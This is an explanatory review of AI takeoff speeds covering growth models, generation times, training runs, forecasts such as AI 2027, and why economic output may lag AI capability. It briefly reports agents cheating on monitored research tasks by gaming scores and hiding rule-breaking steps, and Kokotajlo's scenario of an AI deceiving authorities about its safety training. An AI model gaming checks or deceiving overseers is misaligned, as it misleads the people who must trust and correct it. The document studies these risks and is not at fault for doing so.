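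In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating just 13% of tasks in every sector is enough to cause explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other fields, so automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services.

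Anthropic's 26% covers one company's research and the 13% threshold applies to the whole economy, so the 26% does not show that the world has passed the threshold. That threshold depends on a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets no ceiling on the gain from plentiful AI labour. If AI multiplies the labour on 13% of tasks a millionfold, this function gives a sixfold rise in output, whereas Amdahl's law allows a rise of at most 15%.

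Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they think are important in reality. As AI workers become plentiful, each extra one adds less, and growth can trail off. They show that AI can overcome this if it takes over new tasks fast enough, much as Tadepalli found for software alone. The 13% figure is best understood as the threshold in a world without bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, the speed of automation matters more than the share of tasks automated at any one moment. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back progress.

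Just above the threshold, explosive growth could still take many decades to become dramatic. In a simple simulation without bottlenecks, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. AI progress could become fast enough to count as a takeoff near the end of that period, but the equations are least reliable there.

Forethought had earlier estimated about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would sustain an acceleration, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Hardware thus makes an eventual acceleration more likely, but it improves too slowly to contribute much to a fast takeoff soon after AI research is automated.

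### Where the data come from

AI systems that do research also need data to train their successors. Developers have mostly relied on text from the internet and on examples of experts doing a task well. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Experts may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that are better than they are.

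In mathematics and programming, automatic checking avoids both problems. During reinforcement learning, a program can check each answer or run the code against tests, so nobody has to write a correct solution. The model can learn methods that no person has used, as long as it sometimes succeeds and the check is reliable.

When a check is poor, a model can learn to raise its score without getting better at the real task. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid steps that broke the rules. As AI takes on more research, someone has to keep designing checks that it can't exploit, and this may be one of the last tasks to hand over to AI.

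Much of AI R&D resembles programming in this respect. An agent can change the training code, run a small experiment and measure the result, so it produces its own data as it works. But more data requires more experiments, which are limited by the shortage of compute. Some results also arrive slowly even in AI research, such as whether a model is useful to its customers or can manage a project that lasts months.

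Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for laboratory results, Amdahl's law implies that faster thinking can at most double the project's speed. AI could choose better experiments or run more of them at once, but cells would not grow faster.

This need not stop a software-driven takeoff, since AI doesn't have to understand cells to write better training code. But it could make the takeoff uneven, with AI becoming far better than people at programming, mathematics and AI research well before it does at biology. An AI that was very good at AI research might also find ways to learn more from each laboratory result, though there is no evidence yet of how much that would help.

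## How fast each round of improvement can go, and where it ends

An improvement in AI speeds up research only after somebody has built it, tested it and put it to use. Ord shows that the time from one improvement to the next one it makes possible largely determines what kind of takeoff is possible. Ord calls this the generation time, by analogy with the time between parents and their children.

A round of improvement can take anywhere from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite a prompt or a tool around a finished model, test the new version and start using it within hours, and the simplest changes take seconds. A new frontier model takes at least as long as its main training run, which lasts about three months or more. New chips take years, and Ord thinks a successor to EUV lithography, the technique that prints today's most advanced chips, would take decades.

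A company can release models often and still have a long generation time. It could finish a new model every month by starting a three-month training run every month. But a model can't help design a run that has already started, so at least three months would still pass between finishing a model and finishing the first successor it helped design.

The growth equation behind most estimates of takeoff omits these delays by treating every gain in software efficiency as immediately available to AI researchers. This matters little when the delays are short. For example, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the noise builds in steps of about a tenth of a second, and an equation for smooth growth describes it well enough. But steps of several months, as in AI research, are long enough to change the result.

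### When the rounds add up to a singularity

Ord proves that AI's abilities reach infinity in a finite time if and only if two conditions hold. First, the time taken by successive rounds of improvement must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds can fit within it. Second, the gains from those rounds must add up to infinity, because otherwise AI would never pass some fixed level.

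A calculation that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of their speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

A singularity requires the total time for all the rounds to be finite, and rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting that condition. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their length would approach zero, but ten rounds would take 2.9 years, a thousand would take 7.5 and a million would take 14.4. The total would grow without limit, so there would be no singularity even if each round brought an enormous gain. If the times shrink as fast as Solomonoff's, though, the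 gains can be modest, and adding the same amount of ability in every round is enough.

If no round can take less than a month, Solomonoff's first five doublings are unaffected and finish after 46.5 months. Every later doubling takes a month, so the singularity at 48 months disappears. But computers still become about 4,000 times faster every year, a gain that would have taken 24 years at the original pace. The table shows the results for other minimums.

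| Shortest possible round | Growth once rounds reach the minimum | Years of progress at the old pace in each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | singularity after 4 years | no limit |
| One month | 4,096-fold a year | 24 |
| Three months | 16-fold a year | 8 |
| One year | 2-fold a year | 2 |

A fast takeoff is possible even if each round of improvement takes at least three months. Growth can keep accelerating without the rounds getting shorter, as long as each brings a larger gain than the last. Suppose software efficiency doubles in the first three months, quadruples in the next three, then rises 16-fold and then 256-fold. After four rounds, or one year, it would have improved about 33,000-fold.

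Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. Ord finds it quite plausible that automation will shorten the rounds to some minimum length, after which growth will settle into a very fast exponential and AI's abilities will eventually level off. Ord also warns against taking comfort in the lack of a singularity, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

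Current data can't show for certain whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on all the later rounds. An r above 1 over some period is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one, and an r below 1 can't rule one out. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and reinforcement learning.

### Why more researchers can't remove the waits

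After full automation a company might have millions of AI researchers, but some of their work would still have to be done one step at a time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over. Similarly, if each of ten experiments takes three days and depends on the result of the one before, the series takes 30 days however many researchers there are.

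In Trammell's model, extra research effort helps only up to the amount that researchers can divide into separate tasks, coordinate and recombine. The growth equation leaves out this limit. Better tools raise the limit. For example, a good simulator lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and Anthropic's agent teams let one project use more AI agents productively.

The effect on a takeoff depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI research effort grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology they serve, an explosion happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

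Trammell leaves open whether these limits will delay an explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks this could bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so a thousand of them may miss the same idea. To see when extra agents stop helping, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for a fixed period.

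Unlike adding researchers, making them think faster shortens reasoning steps that have to happen in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that major new insights depend on such sequences. More agents would therefore not produce them sooner, but an AI that thought 100 times faster than a person could do a year of this reasoning in a few days. The claim about extra agents is too strong, because a hundred agents trying different approaches are more likely than one to find an insight early by luck. But speed probably does matter more than numbers. Forethought calculates that 30 times as many researchers would make software progress 2.8 times faster, while researchers who think 30 times faster would make it 5.5 times faster.

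### Training time

Faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run, because chips spend that time on calculations, and many of these have to wait for earlier results. If every improvement needed a new three-month run, AI could go through at most four rounds a year. People who expect a faster takeoff reply that companies can make training more efficient or improve a finished model without repeating the main run.

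A company that needs half as much compute to train a model can, in principle, finish the run in half the time on the same chips. Software efficiency has recently tripled every year. At that rate, cutting a three-month run to one month would use up a year of software progress, and cutting it to a week would use up about 2.3 years. If research became eight times faster, those 2.3 years of progress would take only three and a half months. Companies would also have a strong reason to shorten their runs, because at ten times the old pace, methods would advance during a three-month run by as much as they used to in two and a half years, and the finished model would be that far behind.

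A company can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten a training run and to train a better model. Forethought tested how much this matters by assuming that training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical accelerating case, the pace then doubles after software has doubled six times, rather than five. The estimated chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year barely changed, at 57% with retraining and 56% without.

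The test assumes that training time can keep halving, which Ord doubts. It also reveals little about very short takeoffs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added training runs to the forecasting model they use at the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The two results are compatible, because a training run of a few weeks lengthens a three-month takeoff by a much larger proportion than a year-long one. Halstead took the model's earlier omission of retraining as a sign that other unavoidable delays might be missing too. Halstead therefore set a minimum of six months, in a random 25% of simulations, for the step from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

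Companies can also improve a model without repeating the main training run. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and others, "AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining". The gains of the 2024 reasoning models, for example, came from reinforcement learning after the main run. Better prompts, tools and ways of organising agents take even less time.

Ord answers that the quickest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that repeatedly redesigned the software around its model might improve somewhat, but it would probably soon run out of gains if the model stayed the same. Forethought also thinks such improvements could have steeply diminishing returns. This is plausible, though nobody has measured how much could be gained from a fixed model if millions of AI researchers worked on everything around it. A takeoff might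 therefore start with many quick improvements, then slow down while the company trains a better model for the next round.

### How much progress before the ceiling

Forethought's August 2025 model, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much AI would improve during a software-driven takeoff. The takeoff starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times faster. The model holds the number of chips fixed and leaves out any slowdown for safety or legal reasons. The estimate depends mainly on three inputs.

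| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research effort (r) after the jump | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Forethought estimated the initial jump from small surveys and a simple economic calculation. Five AI researchers thought such a workforce would make AI progress about five times faster overall, which Forethought translated into ten times faster for software. The calculation gave 15 times. Forethought chose a lower median because less capable AI would already have made many of the easiest improvements.

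The values of r already take into account a fixed supply of compute for experiments. Forethought started from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and made five adjustments, which raised it to 4 and then lowered it to 1.2. Several of the adjustments were rough guesses, so the wide range is more informative than the median.

Software improvements have a ceiling, since no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. Forethought estimated how far away the ceiling is by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain does roughly 10^24 calculations in a lifetime of learning, and Forethought assumed that the first AI able to fully automate research would need 10^28 to train, so training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. Forethought widened this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

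Human learning is probably far from the best possible, too. By the standards of language models, the brain sees much too little data for its size. People also spend most of their time learning things that have nothing to do with AI research, and can share what they know only through slow, imprecise language. Forethought estimated a range for each of seven such factors, multiplied them and lowered the top of the resulting range to avoid counting the same gain twice. It concluded that software could become 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than human learning. Including the gap between AI and the brain, the total improvement is between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. At a tenfold rise in effective compute each year, this is 6 to 16 years of progress.

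Forethought calls the ceiling a massive remaining uncertainty. Even the lowest figure, a factor of a million, is far beyond anything developers have achieved so far. It is over a thousand times larger than the 700-fold fall since 2019 in the compute needed to match GPT-2. The comparison is imperfect, because the ceiling concerns how good a model could become with the same training compute, while the GPT-2 figure concerns how little compute developers need to match an old one.

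Progress could also stop well below this ceiling. Ord points out that even the best neural network might be much worse than some other kind of program, and that training data might lack what AI needs to learn in many fields. A system could become so large and complex that it is too hard to improve. In Forethought's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, so in the median case progress accelerates for a while and then slows down.

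Forethought ran many simulations, drawing the values of the inputs at random each time. About 60% of the simulations produced more than three years of overall AI progress in one year, and about 20% produced more than ten years of progress in one year. In about 40%, three years of progress took four months or less. For comparison, about three years passed between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, and another three between the first ChatGPT and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models.

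The one-year results closely follow the assumed size of the initial jump in the pace of software progress. Forethought credits software with half of recent progress, so getting three years of overall progress from software alone takes six years of software progress. If the pace stayed constant after the jump, a sixfold jump would be enough to fit three years of overall progress into one, and a 20-fold jump would be enough to fit ten. Under Forethought's assumed range, the chances of jumps at least that large are 60% and 17%, almost the same as the final results. Feedback after the jump seems to matter mostly for shorter bursts. Without it, about 21% of simulations would fit three years of progress into four months, half as many as in the full model.

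Forethought also tried a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year stayed at about 60%, but the chance of ten years in one rose to 32%, probably because this version used a higher r and a more distant ceiling. In either version, 30 years of progress in one would require an entirely new approach to AI or an implausibly distant ceiling.

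### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

Some forecasters expect a much larger change within about a year. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why the scenario moves so fast. They assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They then estimate how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help, and divide that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

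| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software research | Time people would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, and a superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecast's medians fit 118 years of human research into 13 months. But the 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. Training time is also a difficulty, because only three consecutive three-month runs fit between July 2027 and April 2028. The forecast holds only if runs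 are much shorter or AI improves a great deal without them. Forethought roughly estimated that its own model gave a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the one in this forecast.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier forecast's separate estimates for each milestone with a single model of coding, research judgement and compute. Its median forecast was a slower takeoff, but it still gave a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence would be as fast as the earlier median of about a year.

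Since then, the expected start of a takeoff has moved much more than its expected length. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged that progress was about 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of that scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Before the assessment, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

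This revision relies on METR's central estimates being accurate. If the true acceleration were close to 1.3, or if extra compute for experiments explained much of it, there would be far less reason to move the date. Davidson treats the assessment as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a later step in the forecast. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. METR's evidence concerns AI research at one company, where agents can test many ideas quickly. Reaching expert level in every field may require data that companies can't collect quickly, and METR's assessment has no evidence about that. The objection is sound, but an uneven takeoff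 could still start with AI research.

Cotra's "naive extrapolation" is simpler still. If AI has already sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, they will build better AI sooner, which will speed them up further, and if this keeps compounding, it leads to superintelligence within a year. But by Cotra's own square-root rule, a further tenfold rise in the pace of software progress would need a labour uplift of about 1,000, even if the problems got no harder. A year is also only long enough for a few full training runs. Superintelligence within a year is therefore possible on this argument, but Cotra is right to call the extrapolation naive.

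METR's assessment has also changed other people's forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many others remain sceptical. Forecast dates can also depend on one uncertain assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the assumed growth rate of AI's time horizon moved the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters have since given more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

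### How quickly AI's research judgement improves

The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference between the 2025 takeoff forecast and the model that replaced it to one input, the rate at which AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has automated coding, the limited supply of compute for experiments holds research back, so writing code faster helps less and less. Better judgement still helps, because researchers then learn more from each experiment.

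The 2025 forecast implied that each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take about 70% as long as the last. In the median case of the later model, each would take 20% longer than the last if judgement were the only thing improving. Suppose the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold rise, would take about ten months in the earlier forecast and six and a half years in the later one. (The tenth doubling in the faster case would take less than four days, so the minimum generation time would probably slow it down.)

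Data on this input are thin and conflicting. The AI Futures Project estimated it from how quickly AI had gone from matching weak humans to matching strong ones at other tasks, which may be a poor guide to research. In August 2026 Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research judgement on tasks with verifiable answers. Lifland slightly raised the expected rate of improvement because of the same work. But Opus 5 did no better than chance on the safety proposals in *TASTE*, which have no verifiable answers.

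Both results could be right if AI's judgement is good mainly where it can learn from clear outcomes, which are plentiful in small experiments but rare in full-size training runs.

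## Why economic output can lag behind AI capability

The forecasts discussed so far measure a takeoff by how capable AI becomes. Many economists and some forecasters instead measure it by the growth of the world economy. By that measure, a takeoff could start years later, or look slow while AI was improving very fast.

The best-known economic definition of a slow takeoff comes from *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the recent rate of about 3%, doubling takes 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore involve much faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

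### Christiano against Kokotajlo

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of a technology than the best one. Before anyone builds an AI that could take over the world, someone should be able to build a cheaper one that could transform the economy, and have a strong financial reason to. Weak AI spreads slowly and very powerful AI would spread quickly, so the systems in between should spread at an intermediate speed. History gives this view some support. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, for which estimates of output are very rough.

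Daniel Kokotajlo makes the fullest case against the definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), written before he worked on *AI 2027*. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI could cause both this loss and faster economic growth, but the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time, so there is little reason to expect them to happen at the same time.

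Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return could come before AI speeds up the world economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be worth the price as the power behind a political faction, but automating ordinary jobs requires AI cheaper than people. Speeding up the economy also means designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take longer than winning a political struggle or a war. An AI with harmful goals might only need to convince the authorities that its safety training had worked. Rival great powers might also keep their best AI off the market.

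Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, but it does show that a technological advantage can change who holds power long before it changes total output.

Christiano's definition can also misclassify a gradual takeoff as fast and a sudden one as slow, as two of Kokotajlo's scenarios show. In the first, AI improves gradually and the world has plenty of warning, but firms take years to deploy it. By the time they have, far better AI exists, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. In the second, a government-backed project suddenly produces human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform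 the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

One objection is that AI can be economically useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to automate about 30% of human tasks, which is a guess, to speed up world growth noticeably, and that by then it could probably also cause a point of no return. He does not claim to have shown which would come first. Christiano has answered that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so firms could deploy each generation before a much better one exists.

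In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky went further than Kokotajlo and expected world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. He also made an argument that doesn't depend on that expectation. A four-year doubling requires AI good enough to double the economy, followed by several years in which nobody builds anything much more powerful. If automated research compresses years of AI progress into months, much more powerful AI will arrive sooner than that.

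*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* suggests that AI could improve steadily yet contribute almost nothing to the economy until shortly before transforming it. In response, Christiano worked through the simplest case, where total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing, so total output had already roughly doubled, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from producing an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times it. Before that, AI has added only about 12% to total output, so the takeoff counts as fast.

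Christiano thought that AI output was already more than tripling each year, though he expected several frictions to slow it. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% to 40–50%, with almost all of it in cases close to the boundary. The two sides therefore disagree less than they did in 2018. Kokotajlo's argument that output is a poor proxy is convincing even if his scenarios are not, because it only requires the delays to differ.

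### Why adoption takes time

After buying an AI system, a firm still has to reorganise its work around it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly restructuring, and that such technologies can lower output at first. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would have no immediate impact on the world.

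Other delays come from law. In Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy lists planning permission and environmental reviews for buildings, clinical trials for drugs, and licences for doctors, lawyers, architects and plumbers. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* similarly argues that if governments block new methods in housing and medicine, very capable AI could exist without making everybody rich. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day. An AI that designs one in an hour would barely shorten the wait for approval and production.

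Physical work adds further delays. Most jobs involve some of it, and robots may not be ready when the software is. Clancy suggests that where no suitable training data exist, a robot might have to learn a job as slowly as a human apprentice, because the job produces data only at that pace. Crops take a season to grow, diseases take time to progress, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can learn why it fails.

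Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate, expects AI to shorten many of these delays. Engineers could launch dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, design more informative experiments, and replace some experiments with simulations. AI that can do all of a worker's tasks would also require fewer changes to existing workplaces than earlier machines did. Clancy replies that these hopes are speculative, and that a different obstacle may hold back each sector, so no single one has to be decisive.

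Few of these obstacles apply to AI R&D. An agent that improves training code needs no licence, clinical trial or factory, and the company that built it can start using it the same day. AI research could therefore speed up well before house-building or medicine does.

### Cheap goods lose their weight

Even where AI spreads quickly, its success can limit its effect on total output. When a product becomes very cheap, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements in making it add less to total output. Spending shifts towards whatever is still expensive to produce. Economists call this Baumol's effect. In farming, the standard example, machines made food far cheaper, and agriculture shrank to a small part of rich economies.

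The formula for combining research labour and compute also shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose AI takes over sectors that account for a tenth of spending, the other sectors stay fixed, and the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 0.5.

| Output of the AI tenth | Its share of spending | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10% | – |
| Doubled | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 times as large | 1.1% | 9.9% |
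| 100 times as large | 0.1% | 11.0% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 11.1% |

The first doubling provides almost half of the maximum gain from this tenth of the economy. If the workers AI replaces move to other sectors, the maximum rises to about 23%. Spread over ten years, that would add roughly two percentage points to annual growth, a remarkable boom but far short of explosive growth.

Clancy uses similar reasoning to explain why a century of automation has not accelerated growth. If machines take over 1% of the tasks involved in innovation each year, they free 1% of the workforce for the remaining tasks. But if those tasks also become 1% harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays constant. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, through electrification, the rise of the chemical industry and the computer age. Growth would explode only if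 automation sped up sharply or became complete.

### The case for explosive growth

The same formula gives a very different result when AI can do most of the economy's work. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% in a year. It calculates how much output would increase if AI labour became unlimited on the automated tasks and people moved to the remaining tasks. The table applies this formula with an elasticity of 0.5. The last column shows how quickly the change would have to happen for growth to average 30% a year.

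| Tasks that people still do | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | Longest transition with 30% annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5 years |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times | 11 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 18 years |

Most of the output gain from automating tasks comes late. Automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Slow growth early in automation is therefore poor evidence that growth will stay slow.

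These figures overstate what AI could do at first, because they assume unlimited labour. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. To get the growth in the table, companies would have to build far more chips or make AI run on much less computing power.

Two of their other arguments rely on AI workers being something that investment can multiply. An economy can reinvest its output in machines, but it can't use it to produce many more adult workers next year. If AI can replace people, investment increases labour too. The larger economy then pays for more AI workers, who produce more goods and more ideas. Output grows ever faster if

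r + d > 1

Here r is again the return to research effort, but for the whole economy, and d is the percentage by which output rises when labour and capital both rise by 1%. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about 0.32 for American productivity, far too low for research alone to sustain an acceleration. But d is usually close to 1, because a firm that duplicates its factory and workforce should roughly double its output, and d would have to fall below 0.68 to prevent an acceleration. Scarce land, energy or minerals could lower d, but Erdil and Besiroglu think such shortages are unlikely to block explosive growth.

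Growth could exceed 30% a year even without new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the hardware and electricity to match one human worker would cost about $15,000, assuming AI software as efficient as the brain. At that price, an economy that invests at least 20% of its output would grow that fast, and many countries invest more. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, such growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The estimate also leaves out robots, and an industrial robot can cost around $100,000.

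Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all of the economy's tasks. The debate between Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy put it at 10–20%, mostly because they disagree about how quickly the last bottlenecks will be overcome. Clancy also distrusts economic models when they are applied so far outside the conditions they were built to explain, which is a fair criticism of confident forecasts on either side.

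Explosive economic growth requires AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work, cheaply and with few legal barriers. A software-driven takeoff only requires AI that can do AI research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone. An AI company could therefore fully automate its research without causing explosive growth until robots and factories catch up.

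### Modest growth after full automation

Philip Trammell argues that measured growth might stay modest even if machines did everything. Growth in real GDP, the usual measure of output, is an average of the growth rates of different goods, each weighted by its share of spending. If most spending shifts to new goods whose production grows slowly, those goods can pull the average down however fast production of everything else grows.

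*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example with two goods. At first only the old good exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. Full automation then raises productivity growth to 30% a year and makes a new good possible. People already have as much of the old good as they want at its current price, so they spend all their extra income on the new one. After 14 years, the new good takes up 66/67 of their spending. After that, productivity in the old good doubles every year, but productivity in the new one stops growing. The old good's share of spending stays at 1/67, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year, which is slower than the 2% before automation.

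Without the new good, GDP would have grown by 100% a year, yet people are much better off with it. Statisticians could record every price and quantity correctly and still measure GDP growth of 1.5%. Baumol's effect usually concerns existing goods that are hard to produce more efficiently, but the new goods Trammell describes could slow growth even if every good that exists today became abundant.

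Jess Riedel objected that the result comes from how quickly people tire of the old good, and that it would be the same if both goods had always existed. If so, this is Baumol's effect again, and past growth remains a reasonable guide. Riedel expects rapid growth as long as some people have ambitions without a natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. The objection weakens the claim that AI would bring something new, but not the claim that GDP can fail to reflect an enormous rise in what an economy can produce.

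Trammell does not consider the example a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI would more likely than not push growth above the 10% a year that East Asian countries reached while catching up. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he draws the more limited conclusion that once general-purpose robots can build copies of themselves, prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse.

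### What the figures show

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of whether AI is starting to cause explosive growth in the United States. By June 2026, two showed strong evidence, three showed mild evidence and seven were neutral. The neutral indicators included growth in output, growth in output per hour of work, and growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

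The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the stock of business assets. Both were rising long before today's AI. The lab compares recent values with the range it would expect if each indicator had stayed around its 2010 level, so an old trend that continues can count as evidence. The mild indicators fit the AI boom better, but some, such as electricity generation and the share of computing equipment in all business equipment, measure what goes into AI rather than what the economy gets out of it.

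Interest rates could give an earlier signal than output, because they reflect what people expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. The inflation-adjusted ten-year interest rate was elevated but not clearly outside its historical range, and the lab counts it as neutral.

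## Whether a takeoff inside AI companies could go unnoticed

A takeoff confined to a few AI companies might barely show in economic statistics at first. Different groups could miss it for different reasons and for different lengths of time, because each sees different evidence. Statisticians record sales and investment, while investors read company accounts and watch prices. Governments can demand internal documents, though they seldom have. The public sees mainly the models that companies release.

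A short delay matters more when progress is fast. If outsiders learn about new systems three months late and progress is twice as fast as before, they are behind by what used to be six months of progress. At ten times the old pace, they are behind by what used to be two and a half years.

### The argument for a hidden takeoff

Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of AI R&D without outsiders noticing, because they use new systems internally first. The argument for a hidden takeoff includes two more claims. The first is that these systems produce better AI, which earns nothing until the company releases it. The second is that once research is worth more to the company than sales, the company will move chips from serving customers to research, so its revenue will fall while its progress speeds up.

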